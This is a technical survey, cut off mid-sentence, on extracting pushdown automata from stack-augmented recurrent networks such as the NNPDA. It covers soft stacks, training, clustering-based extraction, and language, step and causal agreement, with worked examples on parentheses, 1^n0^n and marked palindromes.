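# Extracting pushdown automata from neural networks with external stacks

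## Pushdown automata, networks with stacks, and what extraction means

A pushdown automaton (PDA) is an abstract machine that reads a string of symbols from left to right, using a finite number of internal states and a stack for memory. It can push a symbol onto the top of the stack or pop the top symbol off, and it can read only the top symbol. This suits nested structure, such as brackets inside brackets. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) note in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* that designers often give formats like SQL and JSON a grammar that a PDA can check without ever having to choose between moves.

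Since 1990 researchers have also attached stacks to neural networks. The network learns from example strings what to push and pop. Extraction means building an explicit PDA from the trained network, in the form of a finite table of moves that a person can read and run by hand. This table can sort every test string correctly and still describe a different procedure from the one the network follows. Showing that an extracted automaton has the right language (a language is a set of strings) therefore doesn't show that it is the machine the network runs.

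### The machine and its runs

DuSell (2023), in *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks*, defines a PDA by six parts: a finite set of states $Q$, an input alphabet $\Sigma$, a stack alphabet $\Gamma$, a transition function $\delta$, a start state $q_0 \in Q$, and a set of accepting states $F \subseteq Q$. $\Sigma$ contains the symbols that can occur in an input string, $\Gamma$ contains those that can go on the stack, and $\delta$ specifies the machine's possible moves.

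The transition function takes the current state, the next input symbol and a string at the top of the stack, and returns the set of possible moves. If $(r, v) \in \delta(q, a, u)$, then a machine in state $q$ with $u$ on top of its stack may read $a$, pop $u$, push $v$ and go to state $r$. The move is a push if only $u$ is empty, a pop if only $v$ is empty, and a no-operation, which leaves the stack unchanged, if both are empty. The input $a$ may also be the empty string $\varepsilon$, in which case the machine moves without reading anything. A configuration consists of the machine's position in the input, its state and the full contents of its stack. A run is one complete sequence of moves on a string.

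There are two common rules for accepting a string. Under DuSell's definition, the machine accepts if it ends in a state from $F$, whatever remains on the stack. Scribner and colleagues' machine instead accepts if its stack is empty at the end. It also starts with a special symbol on the stack, which lets it detect when it has reached the bottom. PDAs in general can recognize the same languages under either rule, but the choice matters for machines that have at most one possible move at each step. Such a machine cannot move once its stack is empty, so under the empty-stack rule it cannot accept both a string and a longer string that begins with it.

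One example is the marked palindrome language, whose strings consist of a word over a and b, the marker c, and the same word reversed, as in abcba. Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993) draw the smallest machine they know of for this language in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*. In state 1, the machine pushes every a or b it reads. When it reads c, it moves to state 2 without changing the stack. In state 2, it pops the stack if the input symbol matches the top, and otherwise moves to a trap state, which it never leaves. People call this a two-state machine because they don't count the trap state. The machine accepts if it ends in state 2 with an empty stack, so it applies both acceptance rules at once.

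| Symbol read | Move | State afterwards | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 | empty |
| a | push a | 1 | a |
| b | push b | 1 | a b |
| c | no-operation | 2 | a b |
| b | pop b | 2 | a |
| a | pop a | 2 | empty: accept |

The machine rejects abcab at the fourth symbol, where it reads a with b on top of the stack. It reads all of abcb without a mismatch but leaves an a on the stack, so it rejects that string too.

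This machine is deterministic, meaning that it has at most one possible move in any configuration. Scribner and colleagues explain that an $\varepsilon$-move, where available, must therefore be the only available move. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible moves in a configuration. It is usually pictured as forking into copies, each with its own stack, and accepting if at least one copy accepts. Forking adds power to PDAs but not to finite automata, which have states but no stack.

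A real-time machine makes exactly one move per input symbol, with no $\varepsilon$-moves. DuSell explains that deterministic PDAs recognize fewer languages than nondeterministic ones, and that deterministic real-time PDAs recognize fewer still. Allowing a deterministic PDA a fixed number of consecutive $\varepsilon$-moves does not let it recognize any more languages than the real-time kind. Nondeterministic PDAs recognize the same languages with or without the real-time restriction. This matters for extraction because a typical network with a stack reads one symbol per step and then acts on the stack once, so DuSell compares the earlier designs to real-time deterministic PDAs.

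### How much memory a language needs

Some languages that seem to need a stack can be recognized with a single counter, an integer that a machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. One example is $a^n b^n$, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a machine for this language with three states and one counter. The machine adds one for each a and subtracts one for each b. Its states record whether the b's have begun, and it permanently rejects if an a follows a b. On aabb the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and the machine accepts because it ends in the state for b's with the counter at zero.

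Correctly nested brackets of a single kind, the Dyck-1 language, can be recognized the same way. The machine adds one for an opening bracket, subtracts one for a closing bracket, and rejects if a closing bracket arrives when the counter is at zero. *Tight bounds for the space complexity of nonregular language recognition* (2011) describes a counter automaton as essentially a PDA with one stack symbol. A stack of identical symbols carries no information except its height. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the stack in their own bracket machine is "in fact only a counter". Learning $a^n b^n$ or Dyck-1 therefore shows that a network can count, but not whether it can store different symbols and retrieve them in the right order.

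The marked palindrome does test that, and the proof is short. Weiss and colleagues consider a real-time machine with $k$ counters, each of which changes by at most one per step or resets to zero. After $n$ symbols every counter holds a value between $-n$ and $n$, so the machine can be in at most

$$|Q| \cdot (2n+1)^k$$

different situations. But there are $2^n$ words of length $n$ over a and b, and that number eventually wins. With three states and one counter it wins at $n = 6$, where 64 words have to share 39 situations. So two different words, $w_1$ and $w_2$, must leave the machine in exactly the same situation, and from there on it treats them alike. Feed it the marker and then $w_1$ reversed, and it gives the same verdict in both cases, although only one of the two strings is a palindrome. More counters postpone the collision without preventing it.

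The same argument applies to Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested brackets of two kinds, because each sequence of opening brackets requires a different sequence of closing ones. Trained networks seem to have the same limitation. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) cites experiments in which the LSTM, a widely used network for sequences, handled one kind of bracket perfectly by counting but could not model two kinds.

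The real-time condition is essential here. According to *Bounded Counter Languages* (2012), two counters are enough to accept marked palindromes in $O(n^2/\log n)$ steps if the machine may move back and forth over the input while doing arithmetic on a number that encodes part of the word. A network that reads each symbol once and moves on cannot do this.

Without the marker, a deterministic machine cannot recognize even-length palindromes such as abba, even with a real stack, because it cannot tell where the middle is. A nondeterministic PDA can guess the middle by splitting at every point into one copy that keeps pushing and another that switches to popping. It accepts the string if at least one copy finishes with an empty stack and no mismatch. On abba there are five places to switch, counting the two ends, and only the copy that switches after the second symbol succeeds.

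A deterministic machine has to commit itself. Suppose it has read $a^n bb a^n$, which is already a palindrome. To compare the two blocks of a's it had to use up its record of $n$. If the string now continues with another $a^n bb a^n$, the whole is again a palindrome, but the machine can no longer tell this continuation from $a^m bb a^m$ with a different $m$, which would spoil it. (This is the idea of the proof, with the details left out.)

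### A stack outside the network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next:

$$h_t = R(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ encodes the symbol at step $t$, and $R$ is a fixed formula with adjustable weights. Attaching a stack gives $R$ an extra input, the stack reading, which represents what is on top of the stack. The network then acts as the controller, and its hidden state determines the stack action (push, pop or no-operation). Gradient descent trains the weights by measuring the error on examples and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

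All-or-nothing stack actions are hard to train with gradients. Suppose the controller pushes whenever a number it computes exceeds 0.5, and on some string it computes 0.30 when it should have pushed. If a slight change in the weights raises the number to 0.31, the controller still doesn't push, so the stack and the error stay the same. The gradient with respect to this action is therefore zero and doesn't show that pushing would reduce the error. At 0.5 the error may jump, in which case the gradient is undefined there.

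The solution is a soft stack, whose operations vary continuously with the network's weights, so that a controller can, for example, push a symbol to degree 0.3. Sun, Giles and their co-workers proposed the first one in 1990. DuSell requires any such stack to have continuous inputs and outputs, to have outputs that are differentiable with respect to its inputs, and, for practical reasons, to run efficiently on graphics processors. Softness does not guarantee a useful training signal, though. DuSell points out that a later version of the 1990 design uses minimum and maximum operations, whose gradients can be exactly zero in some states of the stack, and that in practice training can get stuck and need restarting from new random weights.

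It is also possible to hide a stack inside the hidden state, for instance by storing its content as the digits of a fraction. Weiss and colleagues mention a construction that pushes a 0 by replacing $g$ with $g/4 + 1/4$; ordinary 32-bit numbers run out of precision after roughly 15 such pushes. For extraction there is a worse problem. Every possible content of the stack becomes a separate hidden state, and Sun and colleagues count how many that makes. A stack of at most $L$ symbols drawn from $N$ kinds has

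$$\sum_{l=0}^{L} N^l = \frac{N^{L+1}-1}{N-1}$$

possible contents. For two symbols and a depth of 20 this comes to 2,097,151. Anyone extracting an automaton would have to discover that all these states are instances of a few rules about pushing and popping.

An external stack appears to remove the need to work out how the network stores its memory, since one can stop the network at any step and list what the stack contains. Only the controller and its actions still need quantization, which means replacing continuous values with a few discrete ones. One sorts the hidden states into a small number of groups and rounds each action to push, pop or no-operation. One then builds the transition table of a pushdown automaton by recording which next state and action follow each combination of state, input symbol and stack reading.

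How well this works depends on the network. Rounding the soft actions is harmless only if the resulting stack stays roughly the same, and small discrepancies can add up over a long string. In several later designs, the network pushes vectors that it computes itself, and these need not correspond to symbols. The network can also store information in its hidden state instead of on the stack.

### Language, step and causal agreement

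Language agreement holds when the automaton and the network accept the same strings. It is the easiest kind of agreement to test, at least on samples, and an algorithm can decide it for two deterministic PDAs. A soft network is not a PDA, however, and its behaviour can change as strings get longer. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on $a^n b^n$ with $n$ up to 100 and found that one number in its memory acted as a counter. The network classified well up to $n = 256$, then began to reject $a^n b^n$ and accept $a^n b^{n+1}$ because its counter was slightly off, going up by about 0.99 and down by about 0.98. An exact counter machine extracted from this LSTM would recognize $a^n b^n$ correctly but disagree with the network on long strings.

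We can infer little about what is in the memory, even from perfect language agreement. Merrill gives the example of logical formulas in which the operator comes first, such as "or 0 1". One counter is enough to check that such formulas are well formed, but Merrill proves that no real-time counter machine can determine whether they are true, because the count does not record which values belong to which operator.

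The stricter test, step agreement, requires the automaton's state, action and stack to equal the network's quantized values at every step. Two machines can accept the same language and still fail this test against each other. One example is the two-state palindrome machine and a variant that keeps the most recent letter in its state and only the earlier letters on the stack. When a new letter arrives before the marker, the variant pushes the letter it was holding and holds the new one. After the marker, it compares each input symbol with the letter it holds, then pops the next letter off the stack and holds that. When it has matched its last letter and the stack is empty, it enters a final state called "done", and any further input sends it to a trap state.

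| Symbol read | Two-state machine: state, stack | Variant: letter held, stack |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1, empty | none, empty |
| a | 1, a | a, empty |
| b | 1, a b | b, a |
| c | 2, a b | b, a |
| b | 2, a | a, empty |
| a | 2, empty: accept | done, empty: accept |

These two machines accept the same strings, but their stacks differ after the first symbol. If a network's stack is always one letter shorter than the two-state machine's, that machine correctly describes the network's language but not its run.

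Any claim of step agreement depends on a translation from the network's numbers to the automaton's states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls a function that turns a network's hidden states into the states of an algorithm an abstraction map. Quantization is such a map, since it sends every hidden vector in a region to the same automaton state. The map should be simple and chosen before the test. If it were elaborate enough to reconstruct the input from the hidden state, it could run the automaton on that input itself, and we would learn nothing about the network from the match.

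Causal agreement means that changing the network's state or stack changes its behaviour as the automaton predicts. If we stop both palindrome machines after abc and swap the top letter on each stack for the other letter, the two-state machine's stack changes from ab to aa, so it will accept the continuation aa. The variant still holds b in its state, and its stack changes from a to b, so it will accept bb. Without the swap, both would have accepted ba.

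A network can pass the step test and fail this one. For example, a controller could push and pop exactly as the two-state machine does, but also keep a copy of short words in its hidden state and use only that copy to accept or reject. Its quantized values would match the machine's at every step, but rewriting the stack would not change its decision. The network would presumably fail on strings too long for the copy, and the extracted automaton would not show this.

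*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for such tests, called the interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and, partway through, replaces an internal value with the value it takes on a source input. The experimenter then makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. For the palindrome machine, the base could be abcba and the source bbcbb. If the source's stack replaces the base's stack just after the marker, the automaton rejects, because the stack now matches bb but the remaining input is ba. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When the base and source are the same string, the swap changes nothing and the score reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy, so language agreement is a special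 case of this measure.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small network that decides whether two pairs of shapes stand in the same relation, meaning that the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. When they set the weights by hand to carry out a known three-step algorithm, the network matched the algorithm under all of the more than half a million allowed swaps. With a trained network, they could not tell from the weights whether it used the algorithm, and they had to learn a rotation of the hidden state to locate the algorithm's intermediate values. In a network with an external stack, an experimenter can read and overwrite the stack directly but still has to search the controller's hidden state in this way.

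## The neural network pushdown automaton and the first extraction method

The neural network pushdown automaton (NNPDA) was the first network with a soft stack, and it came with a method for extracting an automaton. Giles, Sun, Chen, Lee, Das and others, mostly at the University of Maryland and the NEC Research Institute, developed the network from 1990 on. In *Higher Order Recurrent Networks and Grammatical Inference* (1990), Giles, Sun and colleagues reported that it could learn two simple languages. The 1993 technical report by Sun and colleagues describes the architecture, the training and the extraction in full.

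The group worked on grammatical inference, the problem of finding the rules of an unknown language from example strings marked legal or illegal. They judged an extracted automaton mainly by whether it recognized the right language, and this shaped their method.

### The controller as a table of moves

The controller has four groups of neurons, each holding one number. The state neurons $S_j$ carry the hidden state from one step to the next. The input neurons $I_l$ encode the current symbol, the reading neurons $R_k$ encode the top of the stack, and an action neuron $A$ outputs the stack action. The third-order version of the controller computes

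$$S_i^{t+1} = g\Big(\sum_{j,k,l} W^s_{ijkl}\, S_j^t R_k^t I_l^t + \theta^s_i\Big), \qquad A^{t+1} = f\Big(\sum_{j,k,l} W^a_{jkl}\, S_j^t R_k^t I_l^t + \theta^a\Big).$$

Here $g(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $f(x) = 2g(x)-1$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $\theta$. "Third-order" refers to the products of three quantities inside the sums.

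Suppose that states, readings and inputs all have one-hot codes, in which one neuron is 1 and the others are 0. Then the product $S_j R_k I_l$ equals 1 for a single triple, the one that describes the current situation, and 0 for every other. If that triple is $(p, q, r)$, the sums collapse to

$$S_i^{t+1} = g(W^s_{ipqr} + \theta^s_i), \qquad A^{t+1} = f(W^a_{pqr} + \theta^a).$$

Each situation therefore has its own weights, which act as one row of a transition table. For example, when the two-state palindrome machine is in state 2 with a on top of the stack and a as input, it pops and stays in state 2. With all offsets at zero, one can write this rule into the network by setting $W^s_{2,2,a,a} = 10$, $W^s_{1,2,a,a} = -10$ and $W^a_{2,a,a} = -10$. The next state is then (0, 1) and the action −1, to within 0.0001. In state 1, the machine pushes with the same stack symbol and input, but that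 rule uses a separate weight, $W^a_{1,a,a}$, so the two rules can't interfere.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a network of this form can implement any deterministic PDA if its outputs are rounded. However, if an empty stack sets all the reading neurons to zero, every product is also zero and the network responds the same way to every input. The stack therefore needs an extra reading neuron to indicate that it is empty, and the group added one for the palindrome language.

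They also used a simpler second-order controller, which concatenates the reading and the input into one vector and multiplies only that vector by the state. In any fixed state, the sum inside $f$ has the form $u_k + v_l + \theta$, where $u_k$ depends on the reading and $v_l$ on the input. A sum of this form can't express "pop if the input matches the top of the stack". The two matches contribute $u_a + v_a$ and $u_b + v_b$, and the two mismatches contribute $u_a + v_b$ and $u_b + v_a$. Both pairs have the same total, so the matches can't both lie below a threshold while the mismatches both lie above it. This doesn't matter for balanced parentheses, because the machine pushes on every opening bracket and pops on every closing one. In *Learning Context-free Grammars*, Das, Giles and Sun (1992) found that even a first-order controller, which has no products, could learn that language. Higher-order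 controllers generalized better in their comparison but did not always learn faster.

Gradient descent may not find suitable weights, or anything like them, even though they exist. Training does not push the state neurons towards one-hot codes. In practice, several state neurons are active at once and each weight takes part in many different moves, so nobody can read the transition table directly off the weights. The NNPDA therefore needs an extraction procedure.

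### A stack of lengths

In the NNPDA's stack, every symbol has a length between 0 and 1. A positive action $A$ pushes the current input symbol with length $A$. A negative action pops a total length of $|A|$ from the top, which may remove several symbols or only part of one. An action very close to zero counts as a no-operation. Das and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.1, which reintroduces a small discontinuity, because an action of 0.099 leaves the stack unchanged while one of 0.101 pushes a symbol of length 0.101.

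Reading only the topmost symbol would cause much worse jumps. Sun and colleagues consider a stack with a length of 0.9 of the symbol a on top, then 0.6 of b, then some c. A pop of 0.9 removes all of the a, so the network would read b. A pop of 0.899 leaves 0.001 of a, so it would read a instead. The network therefore always reads the top of the stack down to a total depth of 1, so that a small change in the action makes an equally small change in the reading. After the pop of 0.9 it reads 0.6 of b and 0.4 of c, and after the pop of 0.899 it reads 0.001 of a, 0.6 of b and 0.399 of c.

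In the technical report's worked example, the stack holds four segments. The network reads it, and then the controller outputs an action of −0.86.

| | Segments, bottom to top | Total length | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.32 a, 0.2 a, 0.7 b, 0.4 a | 1.62 | 0.4 a, 0.6 b |
| After a pop of 0.86 | 0.32 a, 0.2 a, 0.24 b | 0.76 | 0.52 a, 0.24 b |

The pop removes all 0.4 of the upper a and 0.46 of the b below it. The remaining stack is shorter than 1, so the reading covers all of it and adds up to only 0.76.

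Rounding the actions in this example can change what is on the stack. Suppose each segment came from a single push of that size. Rounded at 0.5, the pushes of 0.32, 0.2 and 0.4 become no-operations, the push of 0.7 becomes a full push, and the pop becomes a full pop. A discrete stack would have held a single b before the pop and would now be empty, while the reading from the soft stack is mostly a. Replacing a soft stack with a discrete one is safe only if nearly all actions are close to −1, 0 or 1. Das and colleagues expected training to produce such actions.

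Sun and colleagues suggest reading the lengths as probabilities, so that 0.6 of b means a 60 percent chance that b is on top. This interpretation is only approximate. If the network pushes a with length 0.5 onto an empty stack and then pushes b with length 0.5, it reads half b and half a. A machine that made each push with probability 0.5 would have b on top half the time, a on top a quarter of the time, and an empty stack a quarter of the time. The soft stack does not represent the case in which neither push happened, so it is not an average over the possible stacks.

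### What the stack rules out

Das, Giles and Sun (1993), in *Using Prior Knowledge in a NNPDA to Learn Context-Free Languages*, list three restrictions in the automaton's design. The stack symbols are the same as the input symbols, a push can only store the symbol just read, and the machine cannot move without reading an input symbol. They conclude that the NNPDA can learn only some of the languages that deterministic PDAs recognize. The claim that the controller can implement any deterministic PDA therefore holds only for PDAs that obey these restrictions.

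A deterministic PDA can recognize strings of the form $a^i b^j c\,a^i$ or $a^i b^j d\,b^j$ by storing the a's with the b's on top of them. On reading c, it can remove all the b's in a series of $\varepsilon$-moves before it compares the a's. An NNPDA that stored the string this way could not remove them all in time, because it makes only one stack action per symbol. The restriction on pushes also prevents the NNPDA from marking a stored symbol, for instance as the first of a block, which a PDA with its own stack alphabet can do.

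A network with a single action neuron also can't replace the top symbol in one step. Sun and colleagues describe an alternative with separate push and pop neurons, where the pop comes first. If both neurons are fully active, the network replaces the top symbol with the current input.

The restrictions make extraction easier. Everything on the stack is labeled with an input symbol, so there is no need to work out what the network's stack symbols mean.

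### One error for state and stack

The training data contain strings and their labels but no information about when to push or pop. At the end of a string, a legal string should leave one chosen state neuron at 1 and the stack empty, and an illegal string should fail at least one of these conditions. Sun and colleagues combine the final value $S$ of that neuron with the final stack length $L$ in the error

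$$E = (v + L - S)^2,$$

where $v = 1$ for legal strings and $v = \min(0,\, S - L)$ for illegal ones. The formula becomes simpler with $H = S - L$. The error for a legal string is then $(1-H)^2$. For an illegal string it is $H^2$ if $H$ is positive and zero otherwise. After training, the network counts a string as legal if $H > 0.5$.

For example, if a string ends with $S = 0.9$ and $L = 0.2$, then $H = 0.7$ and the network accepts. The error is 0.09 if the string was legal and 0.49 if it was illegal. If instead $L = 1.3$, the network rejects. The error for an illegal string is then zero, even though the state neuron is close to its accepting value, because the leftover stack makes $H$ negative.

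In theory, either condition would be enough by itself. In a later revision of the technical report, Sun and colleagues say that they first tried training with only one condition and failed. The stack actions always converged to pop when they required only an empty stack, and training had no effect on the actions when they required only the right final state. They suspect that the combined error has fewer poor solutions where gradient descent can get stuck.

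Even the combined error does not force the network to use its stack. Das and colleagues trained an NNPDA to check whether a symbol occurs an odd or even number of times, and it learned to do so with its states alone, as a finite automaton can. The error also constrains the network only loosely on illegal strings, since any sufficiently large leftover stack satisfies it.

To reduce this error, the group used real-time recurrent learning, an algorithm that carries the derivative of every state and action with respect to every weight forward through the string. The stack reading doesn't fit this scheme. If the next reading depended only on the current state, action, reading and input, the whole system would be a finite automaton once one rounded its values. And the reading really does depend on the distant past. When a machine pushes ten symbols and then pops nine, it reads the very first symbol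 again. An exact derivative would need the full history of the stack, so Sun and colleagues use the approximation

$$\frac{\partial R_k^t}{\partial W} \approx (\delta_{k,\text{top}} - \delta_{k,\text{bottom}})\, \frac{\partial A^t}{\partial W},$$

where $\delta_{k,\text{top}}$ is 1 if $k$ is the symbol at the top of the depth-1 reading and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_{k,\text{bottom}}$ does the same for the bottom of the reading. Raising the latest action slightly adds a little of the top symbol and pushes the same amount of the bottom symbol out of view, as in the example with a, b and c. The approximation ignores the influence of all earlier actions. It is reasonable when actions are already near 1 or −1 or when strings are short, which is one reason to begin training with short strings.

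### Four steps from network to automaton

The extraction starts by rounding the actions. Values above 0.5 become a push, values below −0.5 become a pop, and values in between become a no-operation. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of 0.5 made little difference.

The experimenters next round the states. They run the network on all the strings that it classifies correctly, collect the state vectors and group them with K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ cluster centres and moves the centres until they stop moving. Each centre becomes one state of the automaton. They choose $K$ by minimizing the average distance from the vectors to their centres, but this rule can't be enough alone, since more clusters always allow a smaller distance. A simpler alternative is to round each state neuron separately, to 0 or 1 or to one of several levels. If the rounded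 network misclassifies strings, they round more finely and try again.

Both choices favour an automaton that recognises the right language over one that resembles the network. The clustering leaves out the strings on which the network fails, so states that occur only during those failures may be missing from the automaton. The retries stop when the automaton's classifications are correct, whether or not they match the network's.

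A tree search finds the automaton's transitions. Each node is a pair of a rounded state and a stack reading, and the root is the initial state with an empty stack. At every node, the experimenters feed each possible symbol to the rounded network and record its next state, stack reading and action as a transition. Each new pair becomes a node. The search ends when no new pairs appear, even though the same pair can recur with different symbols further down the stack.

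Finally, Sun and colleagues merge equivalent states. They point out that PDAs in general have no minimization algorithm, whereas finite automata do. So they treat each combination of input, reading and action as a single input symbol. The transition "on input 0 with 1 on top, pop" becomes a transition on the symbol (0, 1, −1), and the PDA's diagram becomes that of a finite automaton. The usual algorithm for finite automata first separates accepting from rejecting states. It then splits any group whose members have different transitions or move to different groups on the same symbol, and repeats this until nothing changes. Finally, it merges the states that are still in the same group.

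Merging states this way leaves every stack action unchanged, so it doesn't reduce step agreement. Any difference between the PDA and the network comes from the earlier rounding and search. The merged PDA isn't necessarily the smallest one for the language, because a PDA with a different pushing strategy might need fewer states.

### Balanced parentheses

For balanced parentheses, Sun and colleagues used a second-order controller with three state neurons and one action neuron. An end symbol marked the end of each string. The training set had fifty strings: all thirty strings of up to four brackets and twenty random ones of up to eight. Training took about a hundred epochs (passes through the training set) in each of five runs with different initial weights. With a hint about attempts to pop an empty stack, it took about twenty. The trained network correctly classified all of the roughly two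 million strings of up to 20 brackets, 23,713 of which are balanced.

The network began to fail on longer strings because small errors in the actions added up, as they do in an LSTM's counter. Suppose each pair of brackets leaves 0.02 on the stack. After 25 pairs the leftover is 0.5, so $H$ can no longer exceed 0.5 and the network rejects a balanced string.

For the extraction, the group rounded each state neuron to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the tree search found four states. Giles and colleagues had printed the raw state values behind such a machine in 1990:

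| State | Raw values in 1990 | Rounded to five levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 (inside the string) | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 (after the end symbol) | 0.89, 0.17, 0.48 | 1, 0.25, 0.5 |
| 4 (after the end symbol) | 0.79, 0.25, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 |

The number of rounding levels affects which states are extracted. A single threshold at 0.5 would have merged states 1, 2 and 3 into (1, 0, 0). Even with five levels, the 0.89 in state 3 is only 0.015 above 0.875, the border between rounding to 0.75 and rounding to 1, so a slightly lower value would have produced a different state.

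The extracted machine is easy to check by hand. It pushes each opening bracket. On a closing bracket, it pops an opening bracket if there is one; otherwise it tries to pop an empty stack, which makes the string illegal. A string is legal if the machine is in state 2 with an empty stack just before the end symbol. States 3 and 4 only test for the empty stack. Sun and colleagues then tried random strings of 50 to 100 symbols, and the automaton correctly classified every string that the network had misclassified.

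### The language $1^n0^n$

The language $1^n0^n$ is $a^n b^n$ with different letters. If 1 is an opening bracket and 0 a closing bracket, every string in the language is balanced, but a machine for $1^n0^n$ must also reject balanced strings like 1010. Sun and colleagues used five state neurons and began with 27 training strings, 12 legal and 15 illegal. Because legal strings are rare, they repeated the shortest ones. The 12 legal examples contain only four different strings: 10, 1100, 11110000 and 1111100000.

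After 100 epochs the network classified all its training strings correctly and made six mistakes on the 510 strings of up to eight symbols, each time accepting an illegal string. Sun and colleagues list these strings as 11000, 1100100, 01110000, 10101000, 11011000 and 11001100. The first four have too many 0s, which suggests that the network was not yet counting exactly. The other two have equal numbers of 1s and 0s, but in the wrong order.

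They added these strings to the training set, trained for another 100 epochs, and found eight errors among the strings of up to nine symbols. After five such rounds, the network was right on all 2,097,150 strings of up to 20 symbols and on 20 randomly chosen strings of up to 160 symbols.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because only ten of the 2,097,150 strings are legal, one for each even length, and a network that rejected everything would make only ten mistakes. The large test is strong evidence that the network rejects illegal strings, and it also covers the ten short legal ones. The long strings add little evidence because a random string of 40 symbols is legal with probability $2^{-40}$. Unless the experimenters deliberately included legal strings, all the longest ones were almost certainly illegal. Whether the network accepts a string like $1^{80}0^{80}$ is unknown.

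For the extraction they rounded the state neurons to 0 or 1 and the actions to three values as before. Starting from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the network moved among six states whatever sequence of 0s and 1s it read, and merging reduced them to four. One merged state combines (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) with (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the merged machine accepts if it ends in this state with an empty stack. Another merged state combines (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) with (0, 0, 0, 1, 1).

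This merger is slightly puzzling because, before merging, Sun and colleagues count (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) as the only accepting state and (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) as a rejecting one, so the standard algorithm would keep them apart. Joining them is harmless only if no string leaves the machine in (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) with an empty stack. That may well be true, but a method that treats each triple as a plain symbol cannot establish it, because it depends on which stacks can occur.

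### An automaton that corrects its network

Sun and colleagues consider it an advantage that the extracted PDA was "often able to outperform the trained NNPDA". This is true for grammatical inference, because they wanted to find the rules behind the examples, and the PDA extracted for balanced parentheses has the right rules for strings of any length.

The same automaton describes the network incorrectly wherever it outperforms the network. The parenthesis network and its automaton agree on every string of up to 20 symbols but disagree on some longer ones, so they do not have language agreement. Giles and colleagues had argued in 1990 that the network had "perfectly" learned its grammars, since they could reduce it to the ideal pushdown automaton. The later tests on long strings contradict this. Being able to round a network into a perfect automaton shows that the network is close to one,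 but the network itself can still make errors.

The rounding causes the disagreement in a simple way. Let $G$ be the function that gives the controller's next state and $Q$ the rounding of states. The original and the rounded network compute

$$s_{t+1} = G(s_t, r_t, x_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = Q\big(G(\hat{s}_t, \hat{r}_t, x_t)\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $r_t$ is the reading of the soft stack and $\hat{r}_t$ is the reading of a stack of whole symbols. The rounded network removes its small errors at every step before they can build up. The original carries them along in its state and in the leftover lengths on its stack. The automaton is a table of the rounded network's moves, so close agreement between those two is no surprise. Whether it also describes the original depends on whether $Q(s_t) = \hat{s}_t$ at every step and whether the rounded actions match as well.

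One can test this by running both networks on the same strings and comparing their steps. For parentheses and $1^n0^n$, Sun and colleagues published only the final verdicts. Correct verdicts up to length 20 make it plausible that the steps also match on short strings, particularly for parentheses, where the machine does so little. They don't prove that the steps match, because two machines can reach the same verdict with different stacks.

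Rules extracted from networks without a stack can also outperform those networks. Wang, Zhang, Ororbia and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, found this in certain cases for second-order recurrent networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages that finite automata can recognize. *Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks using a symbolic machine learning algorithm* warns that fidelity, the match between the rules and the network, can suffer when an extraction method limits the number of clusters or explores only some of the network's states.

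Rounding removes the small lengths left on the stack, but these help determine which strings the parenthesis network accepts. An automaton would have to track them to describe the network faithfully on long strings.

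## The marked palindrome language: a hard extraction and its flaws

Unlike parentheses and $1^n0^n$, the marked palindrome language requires more than a counter. Sun and colleagues could not teach this language to a second- or third-order controller, even with hints. They succeeded after changing how the controller computes its action and adding information to the training.

The language is still hard for networks without a stack. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of network on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500, about half of them legal. The best simple recurrent network and the best LSTM each reached 95 percent accuracy, and the best transformer reached 87 percent.

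### Push before the marker, pop after it

Suppose that a is on top of the stack and the next input is also a. The two-state machine pushes if it has not yet read c and pops if it has. Only the state can tell the controller which of the two to do. With the input and the reading fixed, the third-order formula for the action reduces to

$$A = f\Big(\sum_j w_j S_j + \theta\Big),$$

which is positive for a push and negative for a pop. The weights must therefore put all state vectors from before the marker on one side of a flat boundary and all those from after it on the other. In other words, the two sets must be linearly separable.

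One-hot states are always linearly separable because each has its own weight, but learned states may not be. For example, a controller with two state neurons might use (0, 0) and (1, 1) before the marker and (0, 1) and (1, 0) after it. The pushes require $\theta > 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + \theta > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2\theta$ must be positive. The pops require $w_1 + \theta < 0$ and $w_2 + \theta < 0$, so the same sum must be negative, and no weights can satisfy both requirements. A second-order controller also cannot compare the input with the stack reading.

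Sun and colleagues also blame the training signal. The string ab is illegal only because it is incomplete, and the usual error function sets no target for how much stack should remain after it. In most runs the network did not learn to push every letter of such strings, so after the marker it had no whole symbols on the stack to compare with the input.

### A weight for every binary state

The solution to the separability problem was a "full-order" formula for the action. The network has four state neurons, so rounding each to 0 or 1 gives sixteen possible codes. For each code $J$ with bits $b_1, \dots, b_4$, the controller computes

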